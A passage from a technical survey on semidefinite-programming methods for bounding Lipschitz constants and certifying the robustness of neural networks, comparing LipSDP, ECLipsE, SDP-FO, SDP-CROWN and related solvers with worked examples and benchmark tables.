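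As with the recurrent network earlier, a certificate based only on slopes must also cover the linear network in which φ(v) = v replaces every activation. The bound therefore can't be smaller than the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which is W₂W₁ for one hidden layer. This norm can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. For the network that computes x, the norm is 2 and the true constant is 1. Fazlyab and colleagues nevertheless treat the norm as a lower bound on the true constant, and they conclude from the small gap in their tests that LipSDP is nearly exact. The small gap shows only that LipSDP comes close to the best bound obtainable from slopes alone.

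### One weight per neuron or one per layer

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of the program. LipSDP-Neuron gives each neuron its own weight, as above. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight per hidden layer, shared by all neurons in that layer. LipSDP-Network adds weights for pairs of neurons, about n²/2 in total for n neurons.

A single weight per layer can lose a lot when neurons differ in scale. The network

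f(x₁, x₂) = (10 ReLU(x₁), ReLU(10x₂))

has Lipschitz constant 10, and its norm product is 100. LipSDP-Neuron proves the exact value with the weights 100 and 1. LipSDP-Layer has to compromise between these weights. Its best choice is 50.5 for both neurons, which gives a bound of 50.5.

Even so, LipSDP-Layer never does worse than the norm product. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the norm product corresponds to one solution of the LipSDP inequality. In the notation used here, this solution assigns every neuron in a layer the product of the squared norms of all later weight matrices.

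### Why the coupled version is invalid

LipSDP-Network was meant to be the most accurate version, but its bounds can be wrong. For two neurons whose inputs change by p and q and whose outputs change by a and b, it assumes that

(a − b)((p − q) − (a − b)) ≥ 0.

Suppose one ReLU's input moves from 0 to 1 and another's moves from −2 to −1. The input changes are p = q = 1 and the output changes are a = 1 and b = 0, so the left-hand side is −1 and the inequality fails. As described earlier, the inequality holds for the inputs and outputs themselves, but it can fail for changes in them because the same change in input can have a different effect from a different starting point.

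Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found the error and gave a network for which the false constraint proves something absurd. After a change of signs, the network is

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which follows the cosine to within 0.09 between −π/2 and π/2 and has slopes close to 1. Both neurons' inputs always change by the same amount, so p = q and the false constraint becomes −(a − b)² ≥ 0. This forces a = b, so the output never changes. The program accordingly accepts every ρ > 0, however small, as if the function were constant.

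Pauli and colleagues also showed that the bound is valid if T is diagonal, so LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer are unaffected. Results obtained with coupled neurons, including those in the original LipSDP experiments, are not certificates.

### Solving the whole network at once

In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues ran LipSDP on a nine-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. For a single hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 28 seconds with 1,000 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000, which is roughly cubic growth. LipSDP-Layer saved little time, taking 473 seconds with 3,000 neurons, because the matrix inequality has the same size in both versions.

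The largest network tested in the LipSDP paper had 500 layers of 100 neurons, or 50,000 neurons. The paper split this network into five-layer pieces, bounded the Lipschitz constant of each piece and multiplied the bounds. This took 708 seconds with LipSDP-Neuron and 216 seconds with LipSDP-Layer. The product is a valid bound for the whole network, but it may be loose because the input change that most affects one piece may not be the one the previous piece produces.

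Later tests allow an estimate of how much cutting loosens the bound. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) applied LipSDP-Neuron in ten-layer pieces to random networks with 60 neurons per layer. They also ran GLipSDP, which keeps the network whole and had matched the uncut LipSDP-Neuron to every printed digit on 20 smaller networks. The cut version's bound was 2.2 times GLipSDP's at 30 layers and 8.8 times at 70 layers. At every depth tested, the ratio works out to a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 per cut.

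### Splitting the inequality between layers

The block-tridiagonal pattern allows the semidefinite constraint to be split exactly into smaller ones. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the pattern is chordal, with one clique for each pair of neighbouring layers. The resulting program, Chordal-LipSDP, therefore has the same optimum as LipSDP. In the paper's largest test, on a network with two inputs and 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons each, a constraint with 2,452 rows splits into 49 constraints with at most 100 rows each. On random networks with up to 50 neurons per layer, Chordal-LipSDP scaled much better than LipSDP, especially beyond 20 layers.

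Xue and colleagues also tested versions that couple nearby neurons. They learned of the counterexample after publication and now note in a footnote that, in general, only the uncoupled version certifies the Lipschitz constant.

Layerwise dissipativity, the approach behind GLipSDP, leads to the same split. Each hidden layer k gets a matrix Qₖ that measures the size of its output change, and the certificate requires that

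eₖᵀQₖeₖ ≤ eₖ₋₁ᵀQₖ₋₁eₖ₋₁.

With Q₀ = ρI and the last Q equal to WᵀW for the output weights W, the inequalities chain together to give |We|² ≤ ρ|d|², where e is the output change of the last hidden layer. The constraint for layer k is

[−Qₖ₋₁, WₖᵀTₖ; TₖWₖ, Qₖ − 2Tₖ] ⪯ 0.

Adding these constraints recovers the LipSDP inequality, because each Qₖ appears once with each sign and cancels. Each Qₖ determines how a shared diagonal block is divided between two cliques, like the numbers s and t in the chain of four subsystems.

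Each Qₖ interacts only with its neighbours, so the computation grows linearly with depth. But Qₖ is a full matrix, and in Chordal-LipSDP's largest test, the 48 shared layers add 61,200 unknowns to a program that had about 2,450. At a width of 1,000, a single shared layer adds 500,500 unknowns, as many as P has for a plant with 1,000 states. With a general-purpose interior-point solver, the computation again grows with the sixth power, this time of the width. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests with 25 layers, GLipSDP took 3 seconds with 20 neurons per layer, 50 seconds with 40 and 339 seconds with 60.

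### Passing one matrix forward

The matrices Qₖ do not have to be unknowns. If the weights are already fixed, each one has a best value that follows directly from the one before. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, base their method on this fact. Dividing the inequality by ρ and rescaling the weights accordingly, start with M₀ = I and compute

Mₖ = 2Tₖ − TₖWₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹WₖᵀTₖ.

If every Mₖ is positive definite, then eₖᵀMₖeₖ ≤ |d|² for every layer. Mₖ therefore contains all the information about earlier layers that is needed at the next layer. The bound on L² is the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ, where M is the matrix from the last hidden layer and W contains the output weights.

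This recursion is exact in the sense that, for given weights, it finds the smallest bound that the LipSDP inequality allows. The choice of the weights is greedy. At layer k, ECLipsE chooses Tₖ to make c as large as possible subject to

Mₖ − cWₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ ⪰ 0,

where ⪰ 0 means positive semidefinite. This minimises the provable size of the change that reaches the inputs of the next layer. The semidefinite program for this step has one weight for each neuron in the layer, and the method never revises a weight once it has moved on. With one hidden layer nothing is lost, because there are no earlier choices to regret. With more layers, a choice that looks best one layer ahead can lead to a worse bound at the output.

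The 2024 paper describes this loss as minor, but the tables in the 2025 paper suggest that it grows with depth. On random networks with 10 to 60 neurons per layer, ECLipsE's bound was 1.2 to 1.4 times as large as LipSDP-Neuron's at 5 layers and 4.2 to 9.1 times as large at 25 layers.

### Bounds without a solver

ECLipsE-Fast replaces the small semidefinite program with a formula. Every neuron in layer k gets the weight 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of WₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖᵀ. The formula does not use the next weight matrix, so it may not account for cancellations there. The table compares it with the other bounds on the three small networks.

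| Network | True constant | Norm product | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP-Layer | LipSDP-Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (10 ReLU(x₁), ReLU(10x₂)) | 10 | 100 | 70.9 | 50.5 | 10 |

Syed and Hu show that the weight c/λ is also valid for every c between 0 and 2, and that ECLipsE-Fast's choice of c = 1 is not always the best. For the absolute-value network, the bound is √(2/c), which approaches the true constant as c approaches 2. For the network that computes x, the bound is 2/√(c(2 − c)), which is smallest at c = 1. These two networks have the same first layer, so the best c depends on the weights that follow.

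They also propose formulas that give each neuron its own weight. One replaces λ with the sum of the absolute values in the neuron's row of WₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖᵀ. With c = 1, it gives the exact value for the third network in the table. Since all these bounds are valid, an engineer can compute several and keep the smallest.

Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that, for a network with n hidden layers of m neurons each, computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. In their 2024 tests on 50-layer networks, ECLipsE exceeded the 30-minute limit once the width reached 300, while ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds at a width of 1,000.

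### Bounds for a small region of inputs

The bounds so far are global and hold for every pair of inputs. A local bound covers only the inputs within some distance r of a given point, which is enough to certify the classification of one image. Within such a region, many neurons may have a narrower range of slopes. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) explains that an earlier method, FastLip, sorts neurons into those that stay active over the region, those that stay inactive and those that may switch.

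ECLipsE-Gen-Local combines this idea with the matrix that ECLipsE passes forward. At each layer it performs four steps.

1. It takes the square roots of the diagonal entries of WₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖᵀ. Each one bounds how fast a neuron's input can change with the network's input.
2. It multiplies these numbers by r and adds and subtracts the results from the neurons' inputs at the centre of the region. This gives a range for each neuron's input.
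3. It finds the smallest and largest slope of the activation function over each range.
4. It chooses the weights using the narrower slopes and computes the next matrix.

For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x between 0.5 and 1.5, the first neuron always has slope 1 and the second always has slope 0. The local bound is then 1, the true constant. If the region includes zero, both neurons can switch and the bound returns to 2.

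This effect can build up in a deep network. A tight bound on the early layers gives narrow ranges, which fix the slopes of more neurons and keep the next bound tight. If every slope is fixed, the network is linear over the region, and its Lipschitz constant is the norm of a single product of matrices. This norm can be many orders of magnitude below the product of the matrices' separate norms. If the ranges start too wide, they widen from layer to layer and the local information helps little.

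The change can be abrupt, as in a test on a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. The network used leaky ReLU activations, with slope 0.01 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and its norm product was 3 × 10¹⁰.

| Radius of the region | Certified bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,804,000 |
| 1 | 938,200 |
| 1/5 | 84,710 |
| 1/25 | 0.00903 |
| 1/125 | 0.00211 |
| 1/3,125 | 0.00154 |

The network's derivative at the centre has size 0.00154, and no valid bound can be smaller, so the last bound is exact to the digits shown.

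### Tests with up to 70 layers

In their largest comparison in 2025, Xu and Sivaranjani used 20 random networks, each with five inputs, two outputs, 30 to 70 layers and 60 to 120 neurons per layer. They set a time limit of one hour per network. The local bounds cover a ball of radius 1 around one fixed input. The table shows seven of the networks, which were split into ten-layer pieces for LipSDP-Neuron.

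| Layers | Neurons per layer | Norm product | LipSDP-Neuron, cut | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Gen-Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 5.1 × 10⁴ | 1.29 | 3.21 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 40 | 100 | 5.6 × 10⁸ | 443 | 844 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50 | 100 | 3.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1,086 | 2,436 | 1,902 |
| 60 | 60 | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 24.7 | 99.6 | 55.2 |
| 60 | 120 | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 360 | 767 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 70 | 60 | 7.4 × 10¹³ | 1,760 | 9,118 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
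| 70 | 120 | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ | 32,328 | 67,676 | 4,764 |

The local bound was more than 10⁷ times smaller than the cut LipSDP bound for 6 of the 20 networks, and larger for 5. ECLipsE-Gen-Local solves an easier problem, since its bound covers one ball and the LipSDP bound covers all inputs, so the large factors do not show that it would do better on the same problem. The results fall into two groups, as the build-up through the layers would suggest. The local bound was at least several hundred times smaller for 12 networks, and the two bounds were within a factor of 7 for the other 8.

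ECLipsE and LipSDP applied to ten-layer pieces both give global bounds, so comparing them is fairer. ECLipsE's bound was larger for all 20 networks, by factors of 1.6 to 5.2. In these tests, ECLipsE's greedy choice of weights loosened the bound more than cutting the network into pieces did.

The greedy choice also affects the local method, because narrowing the slope ranges can weaken a greedy solution. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that it never weakens the optimum of the full program. For a ReLU network with 15 layers of 10 neurons, the local bound was 35.0, although ECLipsE had already proved a bound of 28.3 for all inputs.

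Errors in the paper's printed slope formulas may also affect the bounds for the networks in the table, which use the ELU activation. ELU equals x for positive inputs and γ(eˣ − 1) for negative ones, so its slope at a negative input is γeˣ, but the printed formula gives γ as the smallest slope. The printed formula for tanh is also wrong when the range includes zero. Between −1 and 2, for example, it gives a largest slope of 0.42, while the slope at zero is 1. The paper's general rule is correct, so the local bounds for ELU networks are valid if the code follows that rule and not the printed formulas. The leaky ReLU test is unaffected.

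Local bounds may help trained networks less than random ones. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons and ordinary training, the local bound was 78.7 at a radius of 1/2. At a radius of 1/256, it was still between 14.6 and 21.1 for the first twelve test images listed. For a second classifier, trained to have small derivatives, the local bounds certified a radius that was on average 6.14 times as large as the radius certified by the norm product.

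### Width as the remaining limit

All of these methods split the network only between layers, so wide layers still require a lot of computation. GLipSDP, which produced the best global bounds in the 2025 tests, returned a bound for all five depths at 60 neurons per layer, for only one depth at 80, and for none at 100 or 120.

ECLipsE took 770 seconds for 70 layers of 120 neurons, or 11 seconds per layer. The cut LipSDP took 1,604 seconds on three processor cores, and ECLipsE-Gen-Local took 1,431 on one. Doubling the width from 60 to 120 neurons multiplied ECLipsE's time by about 5, less than the factor of 16 that the m⁴ estimate predicts, probably because fixed overheads matter at these sizes. If the time grew as m⁴ beyond 120 neurons, a layer of 10,000 neurons would take about 17 years.

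The closed-form bounds can handle much wider layers. ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3 seconds per layer. If the time grows with the cube of the width, a layer of 10,000 neurons would take about five minutes, and its matrix M would fill 0.8 gigabytes. But these bounds are much weaker. For the network with 70 layers of 120 neurons, ECLipsE-Fast gave a bound of 3.1 × 10⁷, about 450 times ECLipsE's bound and 950 times that of the cut LipSDP.

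### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Because the layer is linear, an engineer can write it as one large matrix and use LipSDP or ECLipsE unchanged. Both papers mention this option, but it produces a very wide layer. A layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image has 65,536 neurons. If it uses 3-by-3 filters on 64 input channels, it has 36,864 weights, while the large matrix has 4.3 billion entries, most of them zero. The matrix M is the same size but usually dense, so storing it would take 34 gigabytes.

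Layerwise dissipativity can avoid the large matrix. For a one-dimensional signal such as audio, a convolution is a linear system that stores the last few inputs. With 64 channels and filters of length 3, it has 128 states, however long the signal is. The KYP lemma gives a matrix inequality whose size depends on the filter length and the number of channels instead of the number of positions. Patricia Pauli, Dennis Gramlich and Frank Allgöwer used this approach in 2023. A layer with many channels still takes a lot of computation to certify.

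## Can first-order solvers replace interior-point methods?

Instead of shrinking the semidefinite program, as in the previous section, we can keep the full program and change the solver. An interior-point method must store and factorise its Newton matrix. A first-order method uses only gradients or eigenvectors, so each step needs far less memory. However, the method takes many more steps and usually stops some distance from the optimum. This loss of accuracy matters less in verification, because an inaccurate solution can still prove a bound.

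### A proof from imperfect weights

Every semidefinite program has a companion program called its dual. In the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, the original program searches over the matrix of products for the worst violation of a safety property, while the dual searches over weights on the constraints. If a solver of the original program stops early, it has found a value below the maximum, which may understate the worst violation. A dual feasible point, meaning a choice of weights that satisfies the dual's own constraints, always has a value at or above the maximum, so it proves a bound even if it is far from optimal.

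One neuron is enough to show this. Let z = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, so that z is at most 1. For any numbers t, κ and λ,

t − z = [1; x; z]ᵀ S [1; x; z] + κ(1 − x²) − λz(z − x),

where

S = [t − κ, 0, −1/2; 0, κ, −λ/2; −1/2, −λ/2, λ].

The last term is zero for a ReLU, and the term before it is nonnegative if κ ≥ 0. So if S is positive semidefinite, z cannot exceed t. The weights κ = 1/2 and λ = 1 make S positive semidefinite at t = 1, which proves the exact bound.

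If the solver stops at λ = 0.8, the smallest eigenvalue of S at t = 1 is about −0.0077, so S no longer proves z ≤ 1. But 1, x and z are all at most 1 in absolute value, so the quadratic form is at least −3 × 0.0077, which gives z ≤ 1.023. The error in λ weakens the bound by 2.3 per cent, but the bound is still valid.

### A penalty on one eigenvalue

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, built a verifier called SDP-FO on this repair. They first rescale the network so that each of its n activations lies between −1 and 1. Adding the weighted constraints to the quantity they want to bound gives the Lagrangian

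c + gᵀx + ½xᵀHx,

where x contains all the activations, and c, g and H depend linearly on the weights. Let M = [0, gᵀ; g, H], and let κ be a vector of n + 1 further nonnegative weights. The bound is

c + ½Σκᵢ + ½(n + 1)μ,

where μ is the amount by which the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M falls below zero, or zero if it does not. This formula gives a valid bound for all nonnegative weights. The solver can therefore minimise it by gradient steps, resetting any negative weight to zero, and never has to keep a matrix positive semidefinite.

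Each step needs the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of M, which the Lanczos algorithm finds by repeatedly multiplying M by a vector. Because M comes from the network's layers, automatic differentiation can compute each product with roughly twice the computation of a forward and backward pass, without storing M. Memory then grows in proportion to n, compared with n⁴ for an interior-point method.

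In the last step, a Lanczos estimate can make the bound too low, because it is never below the true smallest eigenvalue and so can understate μ. The factor n + 1 multiplies the error, so with 10,000 activations, an error of 10⁻⁴ in the eigenvalue changes the bound by 0.5. Dathathri and colleagues therefore compute the final bound from a full eigendecomposition. On a large convolutional network this took 5 minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for an iteration with Lanczos. If the time grows as n³, it would take more than a year on a network with 50 times as many activations.

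### Networks with up to 20,000 activations

In 2020, among networks not trained to be easy to verify, SDP-FO could verify ones about ten times larger than earlier methods could. The smaller convolutional network, CNN-A, had about 200,000 parameters and 10,000 activations, and the larger, CNN-B, had about 2 million parameters and 20,000 activations. The fully connected networks had about 1,000 activations each.

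The table gives verified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. The attack column is an upper limit, because an attack may miss some harmful perturbations.

| Images | Network | Attack | SDP-FO | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Fully connected, adversarial training | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 |
| Digits | Fully connected, ordinary training | 46.6 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
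| Digits | CNN-A | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| Photographs | CNN-A | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| Photographs | CNN-B | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |

For the first network, an interior-point solver had earlier verified 82 per cent. SDP-FO did better because it started from tighter activation ranges, computed with CROWN. When both solvers solved the same program, SDP-FO's bounds were slightly worse.

On one GPU, SDP-FO took up to 15 minutes per problem for the fully connected networks and up to three hours for the convolutional ones. It can also check properties that are quadratic in the activations. For a network that generates images of digits from a short code, its proven guarantees came close to the limits found by attacks when perturbations of the code were small.

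On photographs, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy was 13 percentage points for CNN-A and 31 for CNN-B, and it widened in preliminary tests on larger networks. The cause could be a looser relaxation or a solver that stopped too far from the optimum. Comparing the results with those of an interior-point solver would show which, but no such solver can handle networks of this size.

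### Lipschitz constants as an eigenvalue problem

In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied first-order methods to LipSDP, aiming to handle ImageNet networks. Their method, LipDiff, rewrites the program as an eigenvalue minimisation problem.

The one-neuron repair shows how such a rewriting can work. For a network with one hidden layer, let μ be the largest eigenvalue of the LipSDP matrix, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. Activation slopes are at most 1, so the changes d and e satisfy |d|² + |e|² ≤ R²|d|² with R² = 1 + ‖W₁‖². It follows that

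|W₂e|² ≤ (ρ + μR²)|d|²,

and √(ρ + μR²) is a valid Lipschitz bound for any nonnegative weights and any ρ ≥ 0. In the network that computes the absolute value, a weight of 0.9 on each neuron instead of 1 makes the LipSDP inequality infeasible for every ρ. The eigenvalue form still gives a bound. At ρ = 1, μ is 0.2 and R² is 3, so the bound is √1.6, or about 1.26.

With many layers, R² contains products of the layers' norms, so small errors in μ can greatly loosen the bound. One of the random networks in the previous section had 70 layers of 60 neurons and a norm product of 7.4 × 10¹³, while LipSDP, applied to ten-layer pieces, proved a bound of 1,760. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits, and an error in the sixteenth digit of the eigenvalue could add more than 10¹¹ to ρ, whose square root would then exceed 700,000. A solver that stops with a larger error would give an even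 looser bound. Cutting the network into pieces avoids such large products but loosens the bound in the way described earlier.

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses an eigenvalue form called EP-LipSDP to analyse neural networks in feedback loops. It has the same optimum as LipSDP, and first-order methods can solve it with much less memory than interior-point methods need.

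### Low-rank factors and operator splitting

Low-rank methods, like the solver for the doubly non-negative relaxation described earlier, store the matrix of products as X = UUᵀ, where U has only a few columns, so X is automatically positive semidefinite. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, needed at most ten columns in their tests. For a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, X has 986 rows and about 486,000 distinct entries, while a ten-column U has fewer than 10,000.

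Local optima can overstate the safety margin, so Chiu and Zhang compute a dual bound from the constraint weights that the solver returns along with U, again with a penalty on the smallest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is close to zero, the solution is nearly optimal for the whole semidefinite program. If it is clearly negative, the search can continue after its eigenvector is used to add a column to U. In the worst case, U may need on the order of √n columns, which would remove much of the saving.

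Chiu and Zhang tested the method on the digit classifiers that Salman and colleagues had used to demonstrate the barrier for methods that treat one neuron at a time. The perturbations were limited in Euclidean length. The table gives the number of images certified out of 1,000 and the average seconds per image. The tool α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branching, which splits the problem according to whether uncertain neurons are active.

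| Training | Radius | Attack limit | Low-rank SDP | α,β-CROWN | Optimal triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156) | 124 (253) | 37 (19) |
| Adversarial examples | 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47) | 672 (24) | 209 (8) |
| Adversarial examples | 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56) | 248 (138) | 11 (11) |
| To be verifiable | 1.5 | 505 | 391 (98) | 316 (64) | 23 (20) |

The low-rank method, run on a laptop, came closest to the attack limit in all four cases. But it uses a general nonlinear solver, and its running time still grows as the cube of the number of neurons.

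Operator-splitting methods, such as ADMM, keep the full matrix. They alternate between solving a linear system and replacing a matrix with the nearest positive semidefinite one. The replacement requires an eigendecomposition at every iteration, whereas SDP-FO needs a full one only at the end. Dathathri and colleagues measured 5 minutes for a full eigendecomposition, and at that rate 1,000 iterations would take about three and a half days. Splitting the matrix by cliques makes each eigendecomposition smaller if the layers are narrow. The final solution satisfies the constraints only approximately, so it also needs to be corrected before it is a valid certificate.

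### A semidefinite bound inside bound propagation

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves a small semidefinite program analytically and uses the resulting formula in bound propagation. The method applies to perturbations of limited Euclidean length, so the possible inputs form an n-dimensional ball. Ordinary bound propagation encloses this ball in a box whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

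To see the effect, let x range over the ball of radius 1 around zero in n dimensions, and add up n neurons zᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ). Since ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of its absolute value,

Σzᵢ = ½Σxᵢ + ½Σ|xᵢ|.

Bound propagation keeps the first term as a linear function and replaces the second with a constant, which is n/2 for the box but only √n/2 for the ball. With 100 neurons, using the ball instead of the box lowers the constant from 50 to 5. The linear term adds at most 5, so the bound on the sum falls from 55 to 10, which is the exact maximum.

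The general formula covers a ball of radius ρ around any centre x̂. It gives a lower bound cᵀReLU(x) ≥ gᵀx + h with

h = −½(λ(ρ² − |x̂|²) + Σφᵢ²/λ),

φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0).

Ordinary bound propagation supplies the slopes g, and the verifier then adjusts λ to improve h. The bound is valid for every λ > 0, however well λ is adjusted. SDP-CROWN adds one unknown per layer, while a full semidefinite relaxation adds about n² for a layer of n neurons.

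The constant h can improve by a factor of at most √n. Chiu and colleagues prove this for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, and rely on experiments for deeper networks. In the example with 100 neurons, the constant improves by a factor of 10, but the whole bound improves by a factor of only 5.5 because the linear term stays the same.

The next table gives verified accuracy in per cent on 200 images. The times in brackets are averages per image, except for the norm product, where they measure one computation of the Lipschitz bound. α-CROWN is bound propagation with optimised slopes.

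| Images and network | Attack limit | α-CROWN | Norm product | SDP-CROWN | Low-rank SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 54 | 1.5 (1.2 s) | 29 (0.02 s) | 32.5 (2.5 s) | 53 (0.3 h) |
| Digits, ConvSmall | 84.5 | 0 (17 s) | 77.5 (0.1 s) | 81.5 (12 s) | – |
| Photographs, CNN-B | 59.5 | 0 (8.7 s) | 33 (0.3 s) | 49.5 (16 s) | – |
| Photographs, ConvLarge | 72.5 | 2.5 (47 s) | 47.5 (1.2 s) | 63.5 (73 s) | – |

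ConvLarge has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, more than three times as many neurons as the largest network in the SDP-FO tests. Even the verifiers that add branching to bound propagation verified only 5 to 6 per cent of images on it, taking almost five minutes per image.

Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, which is why the simple norm product does so well. The results therefore do not show how SDP-CROWN would perform on networks trained in the ordinary way.

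The SDP-CROWN paper describes the method's tightness as approaching that of full semidefinite methods, but its results table gives little support for this. The low-rank SDP finished only on the fully connected network, where it verified 53 per cent of the images. SDP-CROWN verified 32.5 per cent there, though it was about 400 times faster. Three verifiers that use branching also verified more images than SDP-CROWN on that network, at 36 to 41 per cent, but took 173 to 302 seconds per image.

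### One program for all classes

Most semidefinite verifiers solve a separate program for each wrong class. A classifier with 100 classes then needs up to 99 programs per image. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine them into one. They give each wrong class j a variable βⱼ that is either 0 or 1, require these variables to add up to 1, and minimise

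z_y − Σβⱼzⱼ,

where z_y is the score of the correct class and zⱼ that of class j. The minimum selects the most dangerous class by itself. The products βⱼzⱼ are quadratic, so the semidefinite relaxation can treat them like the other products in the program.

They also remove neurons that stay active for every allowed input, replacing each with its linear formula. This shrinks the matrices but creates products between distant layers. The program can only bound these products, so the result may be weaker.

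The table compares the single program with two versions that treat each class separately. The stronger version adds constraints made by multiplying known inequalities. Each entry gives the number of images certified out of those classified correctly, and the mean time per image in seconds, summed over all classes.

| Network | Classes | Single program | Per class, stronger | Per class, simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
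| 9x100 | 10 | 25 of 96 (5,896) | 41 of 96 (3,699) | 41 of 96 (559) |
| 9x200 | 10 | 71 of 100 (5,054) | 56 of 100 (12,184) | 56 of 100 (906) |
| FCNNA | 100 | 121 of 139 (2,091) | – (92,776) | – (72,136) |

The single program is worth using when there are many classes. On the 100-class network it was about 34 times faster than the simpler per-class version, although Boyer and colleagues could time each per-class version on only one image. With ten classes, the simpler version was faster on both networks and certified more images on 9x100.

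These times come from MOSEK, an interior-point solver, on 64 processor cores. The saving comes from the formulation and does not depend on the solver. Boyer and colleagues suggest that a conic bundle method, which builds its steps from eigenvectors, could speed up the computation further.

### Deep networks and vanishing interiors

Changing the solver does not help if the semidefinite program is badly conditioned. An interior-point method needs a strictly feasible point, which is a positive definite matrix that satisfies all the constraints. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues found in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) that such points tend to disappear as networks get deeper.

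Solvers lose accuracy when their unknowns become very large, which happens when they compute a tight bound on the output of a neuron that never becomes active. The output z satisfies z² ≤ 0, so the matrix of products has a zero on its diagonal and cannot be positive definite. To prove z ≤ t from this constraint, the dual needs a weight λ for which t − z + λz² is never negative, which means t ≥ 1/(4λ). Every positive λ gives a valid bound, but none gives the exact bound of 0, and proving z ≤ 10⁻⁶ takes a weight of at least 250,000.

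Bound propagation can find some inactive neurons in advance, and Ueda and colleagues removed these before their tests. To check for a strictly feasible point, they computed the largest s for which some feasible matrix has all eigenvalues at or above s. The program is strictly feasible exactly when this s is positive. They used networks with 20 neurons per layer, digit images reduced to 5 by 5 pixels, and 512-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 64-bit.

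| Layers | Problems the solver finished | Average largest s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 98% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 98% | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 | 98% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 18% | about 0 |
| 16 | 0% | about 0 |

Up to eight layers, s fell by a factor of 12 to 23 with every two added layers. Networks from earlier verification research, with two to nine layers of 100 neurons each, also had values of s at or near zero, whether or not they were trained for robustness.

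Ueda and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the equality describing the ReLU and to the upper bounds on neuron outputs. They designed five remedies to restore feasibility and used them to solve 88 per cent of the problems that existing methods could not solve, accounting for 41 per cent of all the problems. Relaxing a constraint may weaken the resulting bound, but the bound remains valid because the relaxation only enlarges the set of cases the program covers.

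They also call the usual lower and upper bounds on each ReLU harmful and of no benefit. Other experiments contradict the claim that the bounds have no benefit. On the normally trained classifier at radius 0.7, Chiu and Zhang certified 187 images without bounds on the neurons' inputs and 381 with them. SDP-FO also improved when CROWN supplied tighter ranges. It seems better to drop the bounds only where the solver can't handle them.

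According to Ueda and colleagues, a missing interior can cause even more problems for first-order methods because they don't use second derivatives. A method that works only with the dual still returns a valid bound, as the inactive neuron example shows, but it may converge slowly to a bound that is too weak to be useful.

### When a solver's output is a proof

Interior-point solvers are accurate, but the number they report is not guaranteed to be a bound. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) reports a preliminary run on artificial attention heads, whose certificates the next section describes. On 230 of 60,154 semidefinite problems (0.4 per cent), the solver reported a maximum below an attainable value, by as much as 6.6 × 10⁻⁴. A user who does not know an attainable value cannot tell which problems are affected.

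Ataei extends the repair of the one-neuron example to general programs with a safe dual bound, which starts from the weights the solver returns.

1. It moves any weight that violates its sign condition, or the corresponding condition for a matrix or vector, to the nearest allowed value.
2. It calculates how far the weights miss the equations of the dual program.
3. It multiplies each error by the largest effect it could have, given known limits on the variables. For the matrix of products, this effect is a penalty on one extreme eigenvalue.
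4. It adds an allowance for rounding errors in these calculations.

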